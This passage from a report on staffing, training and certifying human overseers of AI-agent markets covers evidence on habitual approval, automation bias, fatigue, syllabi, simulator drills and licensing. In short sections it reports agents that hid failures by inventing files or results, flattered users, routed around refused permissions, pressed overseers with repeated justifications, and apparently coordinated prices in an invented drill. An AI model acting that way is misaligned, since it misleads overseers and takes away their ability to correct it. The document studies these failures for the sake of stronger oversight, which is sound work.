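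In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission requests. This alone isn't enough to show that they are careless, since most commands are harmless. But the same customers reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users can more easily disagree with a plan over taste, and they can also see from it what the agent is trying to achieve, which may not be clear from a single command.

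Even an alert overseer can't properly judge a request that leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that the user's review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Similarly, a request to "pay €30 to data agent" doesn't show an overseer what the data contains or where it came from.

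Pressure to finish can produce the same behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery deadlines instead of growing trust. A service that relaxed its rules because overseers nearly always approved a certain kind of deal could be basing a permanent policy on approvals they gave because they were tired.

Habits also form over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the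 same projects, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient towards everyone. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would make part of the change sensible. The study did not measure how many faults the approved code contained.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they oversee AI agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way: 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long developers had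 used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. All the findings rely on developers' own reports of their behavior.

### Failing to tell good advice from bad

An overseer in a tiered service will usually see a case with a monitor's recommendation attached. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on a similar arrangement, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay.

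Gaudeul and colleagues compared three groups of professionals. One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The third received recommendations from a "generic" system that used both, and that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two systems equally often, in 55% of cases, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system from discriminating. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences.

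The professionals did not follow good advice more than bad, but this does not clearly show blind deference. With two applicants to choose from, someone tossing a coin would follow the advice half the time, and the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the work, reported earlier that overseers largely ignored the AI system. The professionals also had a financial reason not to favour the good advice, because their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic system was more accurate in the researchers' own tests. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a problem of incentives or unclear instructions.

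*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer, and another in which Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice. In both studies, a person decided what to do with a system's single answer about one case. An AI agent, however, may have made its mistake many steps earlier and may already have acted on it.

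Automation bias is also hard to detect outside an experiment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can say a system has misled an overseer without knowing the right decision. Researchers know the right decision in an experiment because they planted the fault. A market operator who sees overseers agree with the monitor in 98% of cases can't tell whether both are usually right or both are missing the same harm.

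### Whether overseeing wears people down

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating an industrial plant leaves the operator to watch for faults and step in during emergencies. Emergencies demand more skill than routine running, but the operator gets less practice because machines now do the routine work. Bainbridge noted that the operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. Watching for faults is also difficult. She estimated, from laboratory studies of people monitoring displays for rare signals, that effective attention lasts at most about half an hour when very little happens.

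In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this irony to AI agents. Two of them work at Hugging Face, but their argument does not depend on the July attack. They argue that agents need supervision while they run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. Good supervision requires attention, knowledge of the work, an up-to-date picture of what the agents are doing and a readiness to doubt them. Long use of automation weakens all four, which is why they write that "oversight degrades the overseer". People practise less, follow fewer details and come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

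Overseer fatigue may also create a feedback loop. Developers often train and judge AI systems by whether users approve of the results. If tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could produce more such summaries, which would give later overseers even less information to judge by.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

- People will adapt, as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults.
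- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but overseers need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and a wrong explanation can mislead them further.
- Well-aligned AI systems, meaning systems that reliably do what people intend, won't need watching. They reply that nobody has shown this will happen, and that training on the approval of worn-out overseers would work against it.

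The argument is plausible, but some parts are better supported than others. There is direct evidence of habitual approval and misplaced confidence among people using coding agents. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mainly from people who let AI do their own work, including a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. Writing an essay with AI is different from checking somebody else's agent, and a brain recording is not a test of skill. None of the experiments described here followed full-time overseers long enough to see whether their abilities declined.

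By contrast, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved from catching 28% of hidden faults in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had performed. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they aimed their checks better. Learning, the researchers' warning that something had gone wrong, or both could explain the improvement. The result suggests that the harm may come less from overseeing itself than from overseeing without practice or feedback, which training and shift design can supply.

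### When the agent argues its own case

Overseers learn much of what they know about an agent from its own plans, summaries and stated reasons. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which chatbots took users' side more often than people did when judging the same situations, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering chatbots. They also cite tests in which agents hid failures by inventing files or presenting unsupported results. An overseer faced with both would be in a weak position, because flattery affects their willingness to check the agent's work, and any check they do make may turn up false reports.

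An agent may wear people down by persisting, without deceiving them. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the limit they had meant to set by refusing. In a market, an agent's owner loses money while an overseer keeps the agent on hold, so the agent might send one justification after another until the overseer relents.

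This is an inference from users who chose their own chatbot or agent. Overseers have less reason to want a stranger's agent to be right. But they may have to read thousands of words of its reasoning before they decide, and the investigators at OpenAI saw an AI analyst adopt an attacking agent's point of view after reading that much of its reasoning. Experiments on overseers are needed to find out whether trained people are more resistant.

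### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because they let a government agency adopt a faulty or unjust algorithm, point to the person who reviews its decisions, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

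A defender of oversight can reply that this criticism applies only to nominal oversight, where a person is present but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the result. Such a post would not meet the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Green's remedy leaves room for this reply, since it would allow oversight that is supported by evidence. But the reply only works if somebody can meet those conditions at a price buyers will pay. If no one can, every scheme in use will be nominal, and distinguishing nominal from effective oversight will not protect anyone.

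Certification makes this dispute more important because a certificate makes a service look more trustworthy to customers and regulators, whether or not its overseers catch anything. A founder who sells certified oversight before measuring how often its overseers catch problems would be adding to the problem Green describes.

### From coders to full-time overseers

Most of the direct evidence concerns people who use agents for their own work and want to finish it, so each permission request is an interruption. Reviewing is a full-time overseer's main work, so habitual approval might set in more slowly. Targets for clearing the queue could create similar pressure to finish quickly. The fall after 50 requests in Anthropic's experiment also doesn't show what would happen after 50 cases, since a permission request may take seconds and a case at least several minutes.

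The code reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed are closer to overseers, because they repeatedly judged work that agents had submitted to a shared project. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers and recruiters did not follow the fair system more than the biased one, despite their experience in the field. High stakes don't seem to ensure careful oversight either. For six of the seven types of action in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers.

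Overseers may catch more faults when they know the subject. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners caught 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups were small. If the pattern holds in markets, a service that oversees trade in commercial data should prefer people who know that trade to people who only have experience with agents.

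Overseers could do worse than coders because harmful cases will be rarer, the evidence may be split among several owners, and some owners will try to evade oversight. No existing experiment combines these conditions, so a founder can take the list of failures from this research but will have to measure how often they occur among the service's own staff.

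## What overseers should be trained to do

Training can reduce some of these failures, but only if trainees practise the tasks where they occur. A founder can write a syllabus by listing what overseers do on a shift and working out what each task requires.

| Task | What the overseer must know | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read an interaction log | What each record proves, and which records agents can alter | Find the few entries that matter and compare them with an outside record |
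| Judge an alarm | What the monitor can detect and where it often errs | Form a view first, then look for evidence against it |
| Trace a harm to its origin | How tasks, data and money pass between owners | Work back through each hand-over to the decision that began the harm |
| Choose an intervention | What each control does and who depends on the agent | Pick the least disruptive action that will work in time |
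| Hand over a shift | Which cases are open and when temporary measures end | Tell a colleague the facts, the doubts and the next step |
| Write up a decision | The market's rules and standard of evidence | Separate what the records show from what the overseer infers |

People often read logs badly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. When the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects. Focusing on the steps gave them useful context but could also give them a reason to trust a wrong answer.

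Trainees therefore need practice choosing the record that would settle a question. In the olive-oil purchase, that record is the wholesaler's original brief, because the condition about confidential data may not appear anywhere else in the log.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers judging an alarm record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. This prevents the recommendation from influencing their first judgement and gives the service a record of how often its overseers disagree with its monitor.

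### A sample syllabus

This syllabus is an untested illustration. It assumes six 40-hour weeks, followed by a month of live work beside an experienced overseer.

| Module | Hours | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| How the market works: contracts, payments, ownership records | 24 | Explain a completed deal from its records |
| How agents and monitors fail | 32 | Predict which of 40 cases the monitor will get wrong |
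| Reading logs and finding evidence | 48 | Find planted faults in original records |
| Tracing harm across several owners | 32 | Reconstruct a chain of three agents |
| Interventions and their side effects | 32 | Choose an action in ten short cases and defend it |
| Simulated shifts | 48 | Three scored exercises, including one where nothing is wrong |
| Handovers and written decisions | 16 | A colleague takes over using only the trainee's note |
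| Law, confidentiality and fair treatment of firms | 8 | Written test |

Reading records, tracing harm and simulated shifts take up 128 of the 240 training hours, because trainees can't learn these skills from lectures. In the handover test, trainees must rewrite their note if a colleague can't tell from it which agents are on hold, why, and until when.

### Sector specialists or generalists

A founder can hire people who know a trade and teach them about AI agents, or hire people who understand AI systems and teach them the trade. People who know the trade are better at spotting deals that make no commercial sense. Someone who has sold olive-oil data would wonder how a €30 table could include last week's stock figures. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, skill in the subject also seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents.

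Expertise gives only partial protection, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The AI system was imaginary and its error rate was high, so these figures may not apply to a working clinic.

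Specialists may also be tempted to redo the agent's work. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, groups from computer science and psychology oversaw an AI system that graded tests. Most participants first tried to grade every test themselves and compare the marks, which would be impossible with 50 cases a shift. They then proposed focusing on tests where they expected the system to do badly, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers. Specialists who become overseers need to learn to select cases this way.

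Generalists can move between markets more easily and may find it easier to learn a new monitor's weaknesses. Some abuses, such as selling "exclusive" data twice, look similar in different trades. But a generalist may accept a price or delivery date that a trader would find absurd, and will need longer to learn what is normal.

No experiment described here compares the two routes directly. For a market in one trade, the available evidence favours hiring mostly specialists, with at least one person with strong technical knowledge on every shift. A service that covers many small markets may have to hire mostly people with strong technical knowledge instead, because it can't afford a specialist in each market.

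### Letting trainees see the automation fail

In the most useful experiment on training methods, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and excluded one who didn't follow instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students spent one session learning to find and manage faults by hand. Before the next session, the researchers warned them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. The students then practised with it.

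Half of the students practised with an aid that worked perfectly. For the rest, the aid stayed silent on two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback to make sure they noticed. All the students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. The groups were very small, but eight of the ten students (80%) who had only been warned that the aid could fail also missed the tenth fault, compared with two of the eleven (18%) who had seen it fail in practice.

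When the aid missed another fault, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared (22% against 18%). By then the first group had also seen the aid fail. Training with failures may therefore teach overseers little that they wouldn't learn on the job, but it lets them first see the aid fail in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt.

The benefit didn't extend to other kinds of failure. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Students who caught this error had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, against 49% for those who didn't. But one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to disprove it.

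Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Trainee overseers should therefore practise separately with a monitor that misses a harm, one that explains a harm wrongly and one that raises an alarm over harmless conduct. Practice with false alarms matters because people can also trust automation too little. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring good advice was the more common and more serious failure.

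*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiment doesn't contradict this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some of the students with the better training still missed faults. The review also found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and no course can correct that if overseers have too much to do during a shift.

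### What recent trials add

Few trials from 2025 or 2026 test ways to train people to supervise AI, and none covered here involved overseers of trading agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on AI oversight as either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Some teaching experiments are only beginning, such as the pilot reported in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then did an exercise with a chatbot.

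A 2025 trial in Pakistan shows why a general course in AI may be inadequate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice.

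Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. But the doctors still had a serious weakness after 20 hours of instruction, so a founder should be cautious about selling a short course as preparation for the job.

Teaching overseers where a particular AI model tends to fail looks promising. An earlier attempt at such teaching had not made people more accurate when they answered questions with a model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) instead measured whether people could predict when the model would be wrong, and found that teaching improved this. Both results can be true, because someone may know that an answer is unreliable without being able to find the right one. Overseers are in a better position if they can respond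 to a doubtful answer by calling for more records or asking a specialist.

Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide which weaknesses are worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct results in the group

Suppose a monitor makes 100 wrong judgements in a month, and 30 of them are on subcontracted jobs, where it also makes 60 correct ones. Coverage is 30% (30 of the 100 errors) and the error ratio is 0.5 (30 wrong to 60 correct), the minimum that Stringham and colleagues used. The course should teach overseers about this weakness. A rule such as "be careful with complex deals" might cover more errors, but it would also cover so many correct judgements that overseers couldn't act on it.

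On-screen warnings are not a reliable substitute for training. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people received AI advice with a permanent disclaimer, answers that were only implied, or highlighting of uncertain words. Each method reduced excessive trust in some conditions, but none generally improved people's ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on the advice inappropriately.

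Feedback after planted faults may have helped participants in the coding experiment, but the experiment had no comparison group without it. Such feedback is easy to include in a simulator because the instructor already knows every fault.

### A 45-minute simulator exercise

In this invented exercise, six agents with different owners sell tables of producers' stock, as the data agent did in the olive-oil purchase. A table normally costs €30, and the seller pays €18 of that to the supplier of the raw figures. Buyers purchase 40 tables an hour, and the sellers can see one another's prices. The trainee sees prices, completed deals and the monitor's alarms, but not the agents' reasoning or private messages.

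The trainee can keep watching, hide the sellers' prices from one another for an hour, hold individual agents or halt the market.

| Minute | What happens | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A handover note mentions one late delivery; tables cost €29 to €31 | The trainee reads the open case and notes the normal price |
| 4 | An alarm reports a failed payment, which is harmless | The trainee closes it promptly and gives a reason |
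| 9 | All six sellers move to €36; the monitor, which checks deals one at a time, is silent | The trainee notices without an alarm |
| 14 | A buyer complains that every quote is the same | The trainee opens a case, if none is open yet, and compares the sellers |
| 17 | One seller cuts its price to €31; within a minute the other five drop to €24 | The trainee records the order of events and considers explanations |
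| 20 | The first seller returns to €36 and the others follow | The trainee sees that the cut to €24 may have been a punishment |
| 22 | The monitor's summary blames higher supplier fees | The trainee looks up the fees, which are still €18 |
| 27 | The trainee must choose an action | The trainee hides the prices and calls a senior colleague |
| 32 | One agent sends a long defence of its price and asks for the measure to end | The trainee asks for records that support the claim and keeps the measure in place |
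| 37 | The trainee writes up the case and prepares a handover | The note separates facts, inferences and open questions |
| 45 | The exercise ends | The assessor replays it and explains each missed clue |

Hiding the prices should give sellers more reason to compete again, because a seller that can't see a rival's discount can't punish it. Holding the five agents that cut to €24 would be a mistake, since it would leave buyers with only one seller.

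The evidence doesn't prove that the owners made an agreement. Each agent may have learned separately that keeping prices high is profitable, and many competition laws treat that differently from a secret deal. In a good report, the overseer would write "suspected coordination", note that the agents' messages are still missing, and ask for them.

The assessor should score detection, action and explanation separately, because a trainee can do well on one and badly on another. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos often recognised that the system was wrong but rarely changed their own ratings. They objected to 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

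To test detection, the assessor can record whether the trainee opened a case before the complaint at minute 14, after it, or never. A trainee who opened a case only after the complaint has found the problem, but hasn't shown that they would find one if nobody complained.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) offers a useful method for measuring how well overseers intervene, although it tests AI supervisors, not people. It replays runs to measure how much damage an intervention prevents, then subtracts a penalty for interruptions. The best supervisor gained a net 29.1 points across 87 runs. Another intervened in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, which a simple count of caught failures would not show.

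In the price exercise, buyers would pay €6 too much for each of 24 tables between minutes 9 and 45, a total of €144, ignoring the brief price cut. If the trainee hides the prices at minute 27 and they return to €30 at once, buyers save €72. Halting the market then would save the same €72 but block 12 purchases. If the assessor counts each blocked purchase as a €10 loss, halting is €48 worse than doing nothing. The €10 figure is a judgement, and trainees should know it beforehand.

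A companion version should begin with the same price rise but give it an innocent cause. In this version, supplier fees go up from €18 to €24 and no seller punishes another, so the trainee should close the case. If the assessor chooses the version at random, trainees can't pass by treating every price rise as a conspiracy.

### Keeping the skill alive

Certified overseers may lose skills they no longer use. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera, got worse at detection without AI after they had used it routinely. Endoscopy is closer to an overseer's work than writing an essay with AI is, since endoscopists and overseers both look for rare signs of trouble. But the study doesn't show how fast an overseer's skill would fade.

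Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, and sharing long or high-risk work among several people. They also suggest that overseers learn to recognise when their attention is failing. These proposals draw on research in related fields, and the paper doesn't test them on overseers of AI agents.

One possible eight-hour shift has four 75-minute blocks of casework, separated by three 20-minute breaks. Handovers take 20 minutes at each end, paperwork takes 30 minutes and practice without the monitor takes 50. The casework blocks add up to the five productive hours assumed in the staffing example. Within a block, nobody should spend more than half an hour just watching a quiet screen, given Bainbridge's estimate of how long attention lasts. These times are a starting point, and the service should change them if its overseers miss more faults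 late in a block.

Rotation works best if the jobs require different skills. An overseer could spend one week on escalated cases, the next on random samples and a third investigating old incidents. Moving people too often would waste their knowledge of particular firms and leave cases unfinished, so an investigator should normally keep a case until it closes.

During the practice period, overseers could judge a few old cases from the original records and then compare their conclusions with each outcome. The instructor should include some cases that the monitor handled correctly, because otherwise the exercise will teach overseers to distrust the monitor whatever the evidence.

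Overseers should take refresher courses when the technology changes as well as at regular intervals. On the same set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five weaknesses worth teaching for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors, but only one for GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. Both models are old, but it is probably still true that what an overseer learns about one model can be useless or misleading for the next. When the monitor gets a new model, overseers should take a half-day course before it goes live, built around cases the model got wrong in testing. The same should happen when many agents in the market change models at once. Mitchell and colleagues would also treat a missed planted fault as a reason to give the overseer a break, a different task or retraining.

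### Where experienced overseers will come from

The first overseers can come from trading, fraud investigation, auditing and similar work. They learned to recognise bad deals by handling thousands of ordinary ones. If AI agents take over those ordinary deals, fewer people will gain that experience, and an oversight service that hires only experienced people will eventually run out of candidates.

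Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. An overseer service could do this by accident, because every well-written decision is also good training data for the next monitor. Overseers who realise this may write less informative reports.

Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the time it takes to reach mastery. In a simulator, trainees can see more price-fixing attempts in a week than they might otherwise meet in ten years. However, a simulator contains only the harms its designers have thought of. Trainees also need many ordinary cases to learn what normal trade looks like and to notice when something new departs from it.

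A service can provide some of this by reserving work for juniors even when a machine could do it faster. The random sample of actions that the monitor passed is a good choice because somebody has to review it from the original records anyway, most of it is routine, and a senior colleague can check part of each junior's work. Juniors could then move on to simple alarms, and later to cases with several owners.

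Training recruits could add about 15% to the cost of overseers in the staffing example. If 12% of the 67 employees leave each year, the service needs about eight replacements a year. If these recruits have no trade experience and need two years before working alone, the service must have about 16 trainees at any time. At €50,000 each a year, they would add €800,000 to the €5.4 million annual cost of overseers, not counting the time of those who teach them.

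Each firm has a reason to avoid this expense and hire people others have trained, but if every firm does so, the supply of overseers shrinks. Markets could share the cost by requiring each member to train a certain number of juniors or pay into a common fund. If monitors improve enough, some of these trainees may not be needed. But a service can reduce its intake within months, while replacing experienced overseers takes years.

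## Examining and licensing overseers

The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that finishing a course doesn't prove someone can do the job. An oversight service therefore has to test its recruits before letting them stop anyone's agents.

A recruit who passes could receive a certificate, which is a body's statement that they met a standard, or a licence, which is legal permission to do the job. A founder will probably have to start with certificates, because a licence requires a law. A market can still give certificates much of a licence's force by contract, if its rules let only certified people use the stop controls.

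### Who sets the standard and who examines

The usual international standard for bodies that certify people is ISO/IEC 17024. Its third edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) distinguishes the scheme owner, which writes and maintains the rules, from the certification body, which tests candidates and decides who passes. One organisation may do both. For an agent market, the scheme owner could be a council of market operators, member firms, customers and a regulator, with no group holding a majority. The certification body should be separate from the firms under supervision and from the oversight service, which may be short of staff and want its recruits to pass.

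A school that examines its own students has a financial reason to pass them, because its fees come from students who expect to pass and a high pass rate attracts more of them. Its teachers may also find it hard to fail people they have taught for six weeks. Even if the teachers are honest, a mistake in the course would probably reappear in the examination. If a school wrongly teaches that agents can't alter a certain record, its own examiner will mark that answer correct.

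Under ISO/IEC 17024, offering both training and certification in one organisation "constitutes a threat to impartiality", but is allowed with safeguards. The organisation must keep certification independent of training, must not suggest that its own students have an advantage, and must not require its own course if an equivalent exists elsewhere. The rule on individual examiners has loosened. IAF (2017), the international association of accreditation bodies, summarised the 2012 edition as barring staff from examining candidates they had trained. The 2026 edition allows this if the certification body can show how it controls the conflict of interest. Anastasopoulos (2026), in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, describes the separation of training and certification in the final draft as "evidence-based, not rule-based".

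Wherever possible, the founder of a certification body should keep the older rule that instructors do not examine their own students, since assigning a different examiner takes little effort. An exception may be necessary at first, when the few people who understand the work are also teaching it. The certification body could then record the test and have an outsider score the recording.

Examiners also need to be checked. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of the new edition, requires the certification body to monitor whether examiners' judgements are reliable and fair. The body may use AI in the process, but experts must validate the results and people must remain in charge. Overseer examinations carry a further risk because the model that marks them may also power the market's monitor, in which case candidates could score well by agreeing with the monitor even when it is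 wrong.

### What the tests contain

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run reactors, and its examination is a useful model. According to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*, an archived description, candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions on reactor fundamentals early in their training. Later they answer 75 questions on their own plant, walk through it with an examiner and operate its simulator. Candidates for senior posts answer another 25 questions and take a harder operating test.

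An examination for overseers could have four parts:

- A written test of 60 questions, taken early, covers how agents delegate and pay, what each record proves and what a sample can show.
- A case file contains the original records of a closed case with three owners, and the candidate has two hours to find where the harm began.
- A simulator test presents ten scenarios in random order. In some the monitor is silent, in some it gives a wrong explanation, and in some nothing is wrong.
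- A market test checks that the candidate can use one particular market's controls and knows whom each one affects.

Candidates should have to pass every part of the exam, because a good memory for rules can't compensate for failing to notice a double sale. ISO/IEC 17024 similarly distinguishes qualifications (education, training or experience) from competence (the ability to apply knowledge and skills). The written test is cheap to run and can screen out people who aren't ready, but only the case file and the simulator closely resemble the work.

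### Setting the pass mark

Many examiners choose a pass mark such as 70% because it is a round number. The Angoff method, named after the testing specialist William Angoff, ties the mark to the questions instead. A panel of people who know the job first agrees what a borderline candidate can do, meaning someone only just good enough to work alone. Each panellist then estimates, for every question, the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates:

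pass mark = average estimate for question 1 + average estimate for question 2 + …

Here is an invented example with three panellists and five questions.

| Question | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which records can an agent alter? | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| What does "completed" prove about a deal? | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Which alarm needs an answer first? | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
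| What happens to subcontracted work when its buyer is on hold? | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| How many harmful deals could a clean sample have missed? | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **Pass mark out of 5** | | | | **3.40** |

A borderline candidate should get 3.4 of the five questions right, or 68%. For a 60-question test of the same difficulty, the pass mark would be 41. If the next version has harder questions, the estimates and the pass mark both fall, so candidates who sit it aren't at a disadvantage.

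Panellists setting the pass mark have to imagine a borderline candidate, which is the method's main weakness. Panels often discuss their estimates and revise them after seeing how real candidates did. Because the occupation is new, nobody has met a borderline overseer, so the certification body should also try the test on experienced fraud investigators and complete beginners. If the two groups get similar scores, the questions are measuring the wrong thing, and changing the pass mark won't correct the problem.

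### How many unfit people pass

Every test makes mistakes. Suppose that 70% of candidates are competent, and that the test passes 90% of them and 20% of the rest. Of 1,000 candidates, 700 are competent and 630 of those pass. Another 60 pass out of the 300 who aren't competent. The test therefore licenses 690 people, of whom 60 shouldn't have a licence:

share of licensed people who are not competent = 60 ÷ (630 + 60) = 8.7%

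A harder test lowers this share but also turns away more good candidates. The pass rates in the other two rows are illustrative.

| Test | Competent candidates who pass | Others who pass | Licensed per 1,000 | Licensed but not competent | Competent but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 20% | 690 | 60 (8.7%) | 70 |
| Harder | 75% | 8% | 549 | 24 (4.4%) | 175 |
| Very hard | 50% | 2% | 356 | 6 (1.7%) | 350 |

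The service in the staffing example employs 67 overseers. With the original test, it would need about 97 candidates to fill those posts, and about six of those hired would not be competent. The very hard test would reduce that number to about one, but the service would need 188 candidates.

A longer test can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose 70% of candidates are competent and handle 90% of simulator scenarios correctly, while the other 30% are unfit and handle 50% correctly. A test with one scenario would pass 90% of the competent candidates and half of the unfit ones, so 19.2% of those licensed would be unfit. A test with ten scenarios and a pass mark of eight would pass 93% of the competent candidates and only about 5% of the unfit ones, which cuts the unfit share to 2.5%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent, and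 a candidate who misses one silent monitor will probably miss the next. Ten 45-minute scenarios would also take a full working day.

The certificate's reliability also depends on who applies. If only 40% of candidates were competent, a quarter of those who passed the original test would be unfit. A cheap course that sent everyone who took it to the examination would therefore make the certificate less reliable, even if the test stayed the same.

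Retakes have the same effect. If everyone who failed could try once more without having learned anything, 36% of unfit candidates would pass instead of 20%, and the unfit share of those licensed would rise to 13.5%. US reactor rules discourage such retakes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required an applicant to wait six months after a second refusal and two years after each later one, and to describe additional training in each new application.

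### Three licensing regimes

Reactor operators, air traffic controllers and the people who supervise Germany's driverless vehicles all watch a system that mostly runs without trouble, and must act quickly when it doesn't. All three need permission to do this work, but they get it in different ways.

| | US reactor operators | EU air traffic controllers | German technical supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
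| Entry | Several years of related experience, a medical examination and long training | Approved training, a medical certificate and a language test | A technical qualification, the manufacturer's course, a driving licence and a check of reliability |
| Practical test | Plant walk-through and simulator | Simulator in basic training, then live traffic | Simulated faults for assistants, but no explicit requirement for the supervisor |
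| Tied to | One named plant | A type of control, then one particular unit | The vehicle, through the manufacturer's course |
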